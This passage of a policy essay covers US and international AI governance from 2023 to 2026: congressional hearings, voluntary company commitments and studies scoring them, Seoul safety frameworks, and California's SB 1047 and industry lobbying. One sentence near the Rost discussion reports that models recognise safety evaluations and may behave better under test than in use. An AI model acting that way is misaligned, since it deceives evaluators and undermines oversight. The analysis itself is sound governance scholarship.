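The hearing on May 16 took place before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules in plain English. Altman proposed these:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
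2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

He said that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest licensing threshold, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment for startups, researchers and open-source projects.

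Many of the senators were delighted. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power stations, which require a licence to build. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal agency. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and preferred to rely on existing regulators and rules for particular uses of AI.

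The doubts were about whether an agency would work. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that regulated interests usually capture their agencies, and suggested letting people who are harmed sue the companies instead. Marcus said that rules could burden small firms so heavily that only big ones could comply. Altman had just said that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on companies like OpenAI and Google. That would limit the damage to startups, but a licence requirement could still protect the leading companies from a well-funded newcomer.

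Congress never gave Altman a bill to accept or oppose, so it is hard to know how firmly he supported his own plan. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying European officials to soften parts of the EU's AI Act. When Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Blumenthal had spoken in 2023 of industries that favour rules in principle but dislike every actual rule, though he thought the witnesses in front of him were sincere.

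On July 25 the subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bengio said that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the servers that hold trained models. He wanted every new model to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. He also wanted public funding for the science of testing, which was still immature. He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, oversee the process.

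Amodei's proposal went further than the companies' recent promises to the White House, because a model that failed the standards could not be sold. He accepted that such standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. A chief executive who volunteers for such a slowdown is more believable than one who endorses regulation in general, although the standards would have slowed his rivals too.

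In Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript* of the July hearing, Blumenthal called the White House promises "unspecific and unenforceable" and backed licensing, outside testing and a new agency. Hawley doubted that the Senate's leaders would allow a vote on anything. The two had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms from lawsuits over their users' posts. In December Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

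The companies moved faster. *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023) notes that the day after the July hearing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to promote safety and share best practices. The economic theory of self-regulation predicts roughly this response when legislation looks possible.

### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary hearings could not educate Congress fast enough. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 guests in total. Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Bill Gates attended the first, on September 13. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and the AI researcher Deborah Raji also attended. Later forums covered work, elections, privacy,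 copyright, national security and what the organisers called doomsday scenarios.

The organisers kept the press and public out, though they published written statements from participants. Schumer said people would speak more frankly without cameras. At the first forum, senators could submit written questions but were not supposed to ask any aloud. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that this let technology billionaires address the Senate without facing hard questions, and Hawley refused to attend. Other critics complained that too many seats at the opening session had gone to company executives.

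The finding that legislators deliberate better in secret gives some support to Schumer's reason for closing the first forum. But those legislators were debating each other, whereas most of the senators at the forum only listened. Their silence seems a worse fault than the closed doors. When Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. If senators had been able to follow up, one might have asked what that role should be, and the guests might have disagreed.

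In May 2024 the four organisers published a policy roadmap. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the rules to Senate committees. Congress did not pass licensing or mandatory testing. The main AI-related restriction it enacted in the next year was the Take It Down Act of 2025, a separate bill against publishing intimate images without consent.

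### Letters, hearings and forums as debate

None of the three formats met all five conditions for a rigorous debate.

| | Open letters | Senate hearings | Insight Forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that events could disprove | None with odds or dates | A few | Hard to judge from outside |
| Shared evidence | A list of references in the pause letter | Written testimony, with some findings held back | Written statements, but no public discussion |
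| Answers to objections | None | Some, under questioning | Guests could challenge each other; senators mostly could not |
| Disclosed interests | Names and employers | Some finances, when a senator asked | Names and employers |
| Link to a decision | None | Bills that did not pass | A roadmap, mainly for spending |

The hearings worked best, mostly because witnesses could correct one another. In May, Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that he had not answered the question. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Senators had seven minutes each, and nobody got him to give a mechanism,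 date or probability. Apart from the Munk Debate in Toronto that June, few public events in 2023 made people who disagreed about extinction risk answer each other at length.

Amodei's claim was easier to check. He said that AI could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably, and that there was a substantial risk it would supply all of them within two to three years. But he described Anthropic's research only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest. The secrecy was reasonable, since the details could help an attacker, but it left Congress dependent on Anthropic for the facts behind a rule that would govern Anthropic. In May 2025, within the period he forecast, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. This fits his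 forecast, though it was again Anthropic's own assessment.

### The executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden acted without Congress and signed a long executive order on AI. It covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and workers as well as catastrophic risks, which is further evidence that concern about extinction had not crowded out all other issues.

For frontier developers, the order's most important part was a reporting duty, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies had to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no publicly known model had yet reached. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what they found when they tested it for dangerous capabilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Owners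 of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days.

The reporting duty was binding, unlike the companies' promises, but much weaker than what Altman and Amodei had asked for. A developer had to report its test results but did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission to release the model. The reports were confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

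The order also depended on who was president. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, calling it an obstacle to innovation. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but did not finalize it before the administration changed. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office.

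## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and how well companies kept them

When Senator Blumenthal called the White House promises unenforceable in July 2023, they were four days old. Seven companies had made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Before major releases, have staff and outside experts attack the model to find its dangers, a practice called red-teaming. The tests should cover biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias, among other risks.
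2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for users to tell that AI made a sound or an image.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests.
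7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they had to lead to binding regulation. At the federal level they mostly did not, since Congress passed no such law and Biden's reporting rule lasted only until January 2025. The commitments don't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that European or Californian law has already released it from some of its promises.

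The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still comply.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most were not trying to beat GPT-4, so under the original scope they would have promised very little. For this group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Companies also had to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and could share information only as far as their contracts allowed. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris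 Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where ten governments and the European Union met representatives of the leading developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that developers and governments should assess the risks of new models before and after release, and that governments should make sure someone outside the company does some of the testing. In its press release, the UK government described this as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies.

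The wording was softer than that. The participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" things, and governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to hold back a release if testers found something alarming. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) to do the testing, but gave it no legal power to make companies hand over their models.

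The companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and the United Arab Emirates' G42, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

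That is a promise to stop, and the White House commitments contain nothing like it. But the signatories also said that their "approaches", as detailed in all eight numbered paragraphs of the text, might evolve with the science, provided they explained the changes publicly. The promise to stop is in the fourth paragraph, so the text, read literally, allows a company to drop it as long as the company publishes its reasons.

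Only four companies had a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, days before the Paris summit or as it opened. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them are among the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. None of the six received an official penalty.

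### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House commitments. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text, and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by December 31, 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. One main reason they disagreed was that the commitments were vague. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a general promise of "protecting children".

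The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

Every company earned the point for describing what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for giving the government nonpublic information. The average score for outside reporting of flaws was 34%. This pattern roughly fits the economic theory of self-regulation, which predicts that firms will mainly volunteer inexpensive safeguards, although the study did not measure what any safeguard cost.

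Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls. Wang and colleagues assessed whether each company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. General good practice in cloud security did not count.

OpenAI scored two out of three. It earned the first point for describing secure research environments that protect its model weights, and the third for describing a service that controls which employees can access them. It missed the second because the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. Anthropic also scored two. It had described an insider-risk programme and controls that require two people to act together, but it missed the third point because its policy discussed tools for managing access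 without mentioning restrictions on access to weights in particular.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insider-threat programme | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access only for staff who need it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |

The other eleven companies scored zero in the study's headline count, and the average was 17%. Elsewhere in the paper the average is 23%, because an appendix gives Palantir all three points by default on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. That would leave ten companies at zero. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's three points but would be only slightly lower without them.

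Default points had a larger effect on watermarking scores, which averaged 92%. Eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce sound or images, and each got all four points because it had nothing to label. Those four points are 13% of the total, equal to Apple's entire score. Excluding them and Palantir's three default points, the companies met almost exactly half of the indicators that applied to them.

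### What a score can tell

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of action, but the company may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against spies. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", though that one sentence gives outsiders nothing to check. The report came after the study's cut-off, so OpenAI's zero for insider threats may reflect what it had published more than how secure it was.

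High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming and said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o. But a whistleblower had told The Washington Post that the company squeezed the model's internal safety testing into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The study excluded press reports and leaks so that companies would control their own scores, but even with them, a yes-or-no indicator would not have captured a rushed test.

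OpenAI also got full marks for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A few months earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, had complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the scheme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. He also thought most companies were technically keeping most commitments, because the wording was so loose that a weak scheme could comply. That seems a better summary of the first year than the ranking.

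Wang and colleagues also scored each company on one flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a deliberately small one. Microsoft had signed the July version of the commitments, which covered only models beyond the industry frontier, so it lost some points over tests it had arguably never promised to run on Phi-4.

Most importantly for policy, the study cannot show that the promises changed anything. It has no scores from before July 2023 and includes no companies that refused to sign, so its data don't allow the kind of comparison King and Lenox made for Responsible Care. OpenAI says it began investing in security years before ChatGPT, and so before it made any promises to the White House. The early signatories may have scored higher because the commitments worked, or because the White House first invited companies that already did these things. Wang and colleagues lean towards the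 second explanation.

The researchers made three recommendations to governments. Commitments should be precise, stating a goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. They should target particular companies or one layer of the industry, since it makes little sense to ask a company that builds no models to guard model weights. The public should also be able to verify them, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing that explains what it did about each promise and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. Anthropic already had a web page matching its commitments to its actions, though the researchers did not treat the page as proof that the company had kept them.

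The Seoul commitments were easier to verify because they required companies to publish a document, but they were little more precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

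### When keeping a promise became expensive

Letting outsiders test a model before release can delay a launch and expose commercial secrets. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, the UK institute still struggled to get early access to the leading developers' models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Access then improved, with Anthropic letting the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June and OpenAI doing the same with its o1 model in December.

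In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, and did not publish a safety report on it for about three weeks. The UK institute received the model only after the public did. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the release experimental and maintained that it was keeping its promises. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deployment, but to consider results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so it was unclear whether Google had broken them, and no one had the authority to decide. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the institute early access.

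Other reports were late or never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. The 2023 commitments were narrow enough that they may not have required one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its report until August, after people had been using the model for weeks.

Companies also rewrote their frameworks. At the time of the Seoul summit, OpenAI pledged not to release a model that scored above "Medium" on its risk scale until safeguards had brought the score down. In April 2025 it replaced that scale and allowed itself to release a model with "High" capabilities if it judged the safeguards sufficient. Safeguards could lower a model's score under the old scale too, so this change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also added a clause, probably more important, under which it might relax its requirements if a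 rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change and try not to increase the overall risk.

Anthropic amended its framework in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its next level of safeguards. After the amendment, its security no longer had to withstand the most sophisticated insiders. Rost reports that outside observers saw this and other changes as a weakening, and that no external body could object or demand a justification. A defender could say that hardly any company can stop a skilled spy on its own staff, and that admitting this is more honest than claiming a standard it can't meet. The timing still looks bad, because companies have the most reason to revise a threshold when they are about to reach it. That is also when outsiders find it hardest to tell whether the science or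 the launch date prompted the change.

Anthropic made the largest retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Since 2023 it had said that it would pause the training of stronger models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Its new policy separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review of some.

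Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures. A pause by one company among several might well achieve little, and Amodei's later argument for laws that slow every developer follows from the same reasoning.

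Critics answered that none of this was a surprise, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and that a promise to pause is valuable because it holds even when pausing would hurt the company. They argued that if a company keeps such a promise only when doing so is easy, it has misled governments that relied on the promise instead of a law. Chris Painter of METR thought the change was understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without anyone raising concern. Painter had already told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

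Even if Anthropic was right about the pause, the critics have the stronger case on what the episode shows about voluntary promises. Anthropic in effect argued that a company facing competition would lose too much by binding itself alone. It published its reasons, so it arguably complied with the Seoul commitments while giving up the most important thing in them.

### Voluntary commitments compared with law

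Rost compared voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, giving each a rating from "strong" to "failing" on six standards taken from political theory. One was the regulation of medical devices that use AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates drugs. An FDA-regulated manufacturer must show evidence to an outside body before selling its product, and that body can order a recall. The ratings for four of the arrangements were:

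| Standard | FDA, AI medical devices | EU AI Act | UK institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifies its decisions to the public | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Makes those in charge answer for their conduct | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Can correct or halt a system | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Lets affected people contest decisions | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
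| Puts authority at the right level | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Survives shocks | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Rost's broad ranking is plausible, but some of the individual ratings are hard to accept. He rates voluntary commitments above the UK institute on the power to correct or halt a system, because developers can fix their own models. But developers can also do this when the institute is testing those models, and no outsider can compel them in either case. By Rost's own definition, an arrangement is failing if no external mechanism exists. He concedes that a reviewer could rate the voluntary commitments as failing, yet he leaves this out of his list of borderline ratings.

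Rost's accountability ratings have a similar problem. For the FDA, he asks whether manufacturers answer to the regulator. For the UK institute, he looks largely at whether the institute itself publishes its work and answers to Parliament. As a result, the institute, which cannot penalise developers, gets a better rating than the EU AI Act, which has penalties. He also writes that no body can impose consequences on developers for unsatisfactory performance under voluntary commitments, but by the time he published, California's SB 53 allowed fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. The law could also give companies a reason to promise less in those frameworks.

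Rost did all the ratings himself, and he directs an institute devoted to the governance of superintelligence, so a second rater would be valuable. He acknowledges another weakness, that the regime for the most capable systems is also the newest and loosest. Six cases can't show whether voluntary commitments do badly because frontier models are hard to oversee or because nobody has given an overseer any power.

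One FDA practice that Rost describes would apply directly to safety frameworks. The maker of an AI device can agree in advance with the regulator on a range of permitted changes, and anything outside that range may need a new review. Under the same rule, Anthropic could have updated its tests freely in 2026 but would have needed an outside body's approval to drop its promise to pause. The regulator would need reliable tests of its own, which are harder to design for a frontier model than for software that reads X-rays. Rost cites research in which models identified safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and a model that can detect a test may behave better during it than in use.

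## 2024: California's SB 1047 and how companies influence a bill

In the spring of 2024, while sixteen companies were preparing to sign the Seoul commitments, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have made similar promises compulsory. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Sponsors in California usually propose the idea for a bill and help draft it, so outside groups were influencing SB 1047 before any company wrote a letter about it.

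### The first text

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as it stood in March. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and any other model likely to do about as well on common benchmarks. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon of mass destruction or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. The developer had to certify its decision under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

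Before training a model, a developer that could not rule out such capabilities had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and follow official guidance. If an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained, the developer could not start training or release the model. The attorney general could sue for damages, deletion of the model, and a penalty of up to 10% of the development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

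Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That was broadly true of the testing and safety protocols, but no company had agreed to face perjury charges. The timing was also awkward, because companies cannot test a model before it exists. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

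### Letters and amendments

The large companies raised most of their objections in the summer, while the Assembly was considering the bill. In June Meta argued that the bill relied on standards that did not exist and that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI wrote on August 21 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules for frontier AI. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. Google opposed the bill in its own name and also supported the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that had opposed it since the spring.

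The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called Wiener's aims laudable but said the bill would hinder investment, weaken America's technological lead and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill.

In a July 23 letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic wanted to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, so that developers would write their own safety protocols and face liability if a catastrophe followed. It was particularly worried about detailed guidance from the Frontier Model Division. Wiener amended the bill in August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account.

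| | March 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing |
| Standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of catastrophe |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior executive, with no perjury clause |
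| New state body | Frontier Model Division, which issues guidance | Nine-member board, which approves regulations |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost without labour, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or in imminent danger |

Some of these changes had nothing to do with Anthropic, and some made the bill stricter. The $100 million floor was in the text by early June. That month an Assembly committee removed an exemption and added mandatory audits starting in 2028. Later amendments moved that date earlier.

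In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) said that the amended bill gave companies incentives to think about foreseeable risks, because their published protocols would count when a court assessed liability. Anthropic still disliked the audits and the remaining powers of the state's Government Operations Agency. It concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it was not certain. Elon Musk publicly supported the bill a few days later.

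Deterrence has a weakness as a way to prevent catastrophes, because the penalties can be much smaller than the harm. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, while the bill's threshold for critical harm was $500 million in damage. Courts could have added damages, but no developer could compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. Anthropic's concern was reasonable too, since a small state office writing detailed tests for future models could easily have required the wrong ones.

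### Two claims about the bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) does not support opponents' frequent claim that the bill would crush startups. A startup would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that the bill already covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's threshold for computing operations, but not the $100 million floor.

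The claim was more reasonable in March, when the bill had no such floor and covered any model of similar performance. A small firm might have built a covered model as training became cheaper. By August, people repeating the claim were describing an old version of the bill. Startups could still have suffered indirectly if companies like Meta had stopped releasing the open models that many startups build on.

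The other claim was that every open model would need a kill switch, so that the original developer could turn off a copy on someone else's computer. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) told the open-source community to "rest easy", because developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled. The definition in the same document largely supported this. It covered copies of a model, modified or not, only if the developer controlled them, which already excluded copies on other people's computers. Critics could still point to loose wording, because the definition did not apply the same limit to the model itself until a later amendment added it.

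The fix did not solve Meta's main problem. Developers still had to take reasonable care that their models did not pose unreasonable risks, and this duty covered copies that other people had modified up to a certain limit. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a cautious company might have decided not to publish them. Whether that is a flaw in the bill depends on whether a company should publish a model that it has reason to think could help cause a catastrophe.

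### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On the day of the Senate vote, the federal AI Safety Institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. The AI Now Institute contrasts the two events in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, arguing that the government had accepted the industry's expertise as the basis of its safety policy, while large parts of the industry fought hard against even a narrow bill.

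Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to basic functions. He argued that rules should be based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he asked a group of experts to advise on better rules.

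The objection about size had some basis, because the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $90 million to train. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left large models without a state safety law too. The objection about settings is weaker. The bill addressed capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a model that can do this is dangerous even if most people use it to write emails.

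Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, a year later, so he was willing to accept some rules for frontier models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, preferring its disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

### Channels of influence

Companies also influence policy in ways that are harder to see than a letter to a legislator. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts about these ways in 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy.

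Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. It means influencing which questions policymakers discuss and which solutions look normal. Several experts thought companies did this by announcing their own safety frameworks and joining the White House commitments, which could become the starting point for regulation. Companies can also move a discussion into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than its critics.

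Experts in 13 interviews named advocacy, which includes formal lobbying, private meetings, dinners and informational events. One said officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Wei and colleagues add that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Similarly, OpenAI called for licensing in the Senate in 2023 while trying to soften the EU's AI Act.

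Research funding came up in 10 interviews. Academics who study large models often depend on companies for money and computing power, and a company can gain influence simply by supporting people who already agree with it. For example, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, whose first grants went to independent researchers working on topics such as how to evaluate frontier models. The research may be excellent, but the funders have a stake in which questions researchers study. At a conference on fairness and accountability, one interviewee asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many of them had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

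Control of information came up in nine interviews. OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 at release than it had about earlier models. Companies can also publicise favourable examples of responsible use, which make regulation seem less necessary.

People also move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. Companies have also paid for technical staff in congressional offices. The former staffer said that more expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could reflect industry influence or legislators' better understanding of the subject.

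The counts show how often experts picked a channel from a list, so they can't measure how much any channel changed policy. The interviews also took place before most of the fight over SB 1047.

### Telling advice from capture

Regulators need some help from industry, so Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached that point, though many were worried. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) later described the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

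The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what is in the public interest. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. It is easier to judge a single amendment by asking whether it helps the bill achieve its purpose, whether someone without a stake can check the company's reasons, and whether opponents had a chance to answer those reasons.

The clarification about shutdowns is easy to justify, since anyone could read the definition and see the gap. The AI Alliance's exceptions are harder to justify because they would have relaxed the rules for models that nobody can recall after release. The Alliance therefore needed evidence that safeguards on an open model keep working after people modify it. Anthropic's request to drop the Frontier Model Division's guidance is harder to judge. Anthropic made the request in a letter that others could answer and gave a plausible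 reason, but the change also spared the company a regulator. That benefit alone does not make the request regulatory capture, because a company's interests and the public's sometimes coincide.

Most of the interviewees worried more about weak AI rules, or none at all, than about big companies seeking strict rules to keep out small rivals, which is the usual accusation from opponents of regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers made little difference when a training run costs a billion dollars. The accusation also fits SB 1047 badly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill even though they could afford to comply.

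*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a better version of the argument, based on information capture, in which a hasty law ends up serving the dominant companies that supplied the expertise. But those companies may also persuade legislators to pass nothing. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can warn of capture to oppose regulation. Knowing who gives officials their information would help in choosing between these accounts.

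### What 2,664 public comments contain

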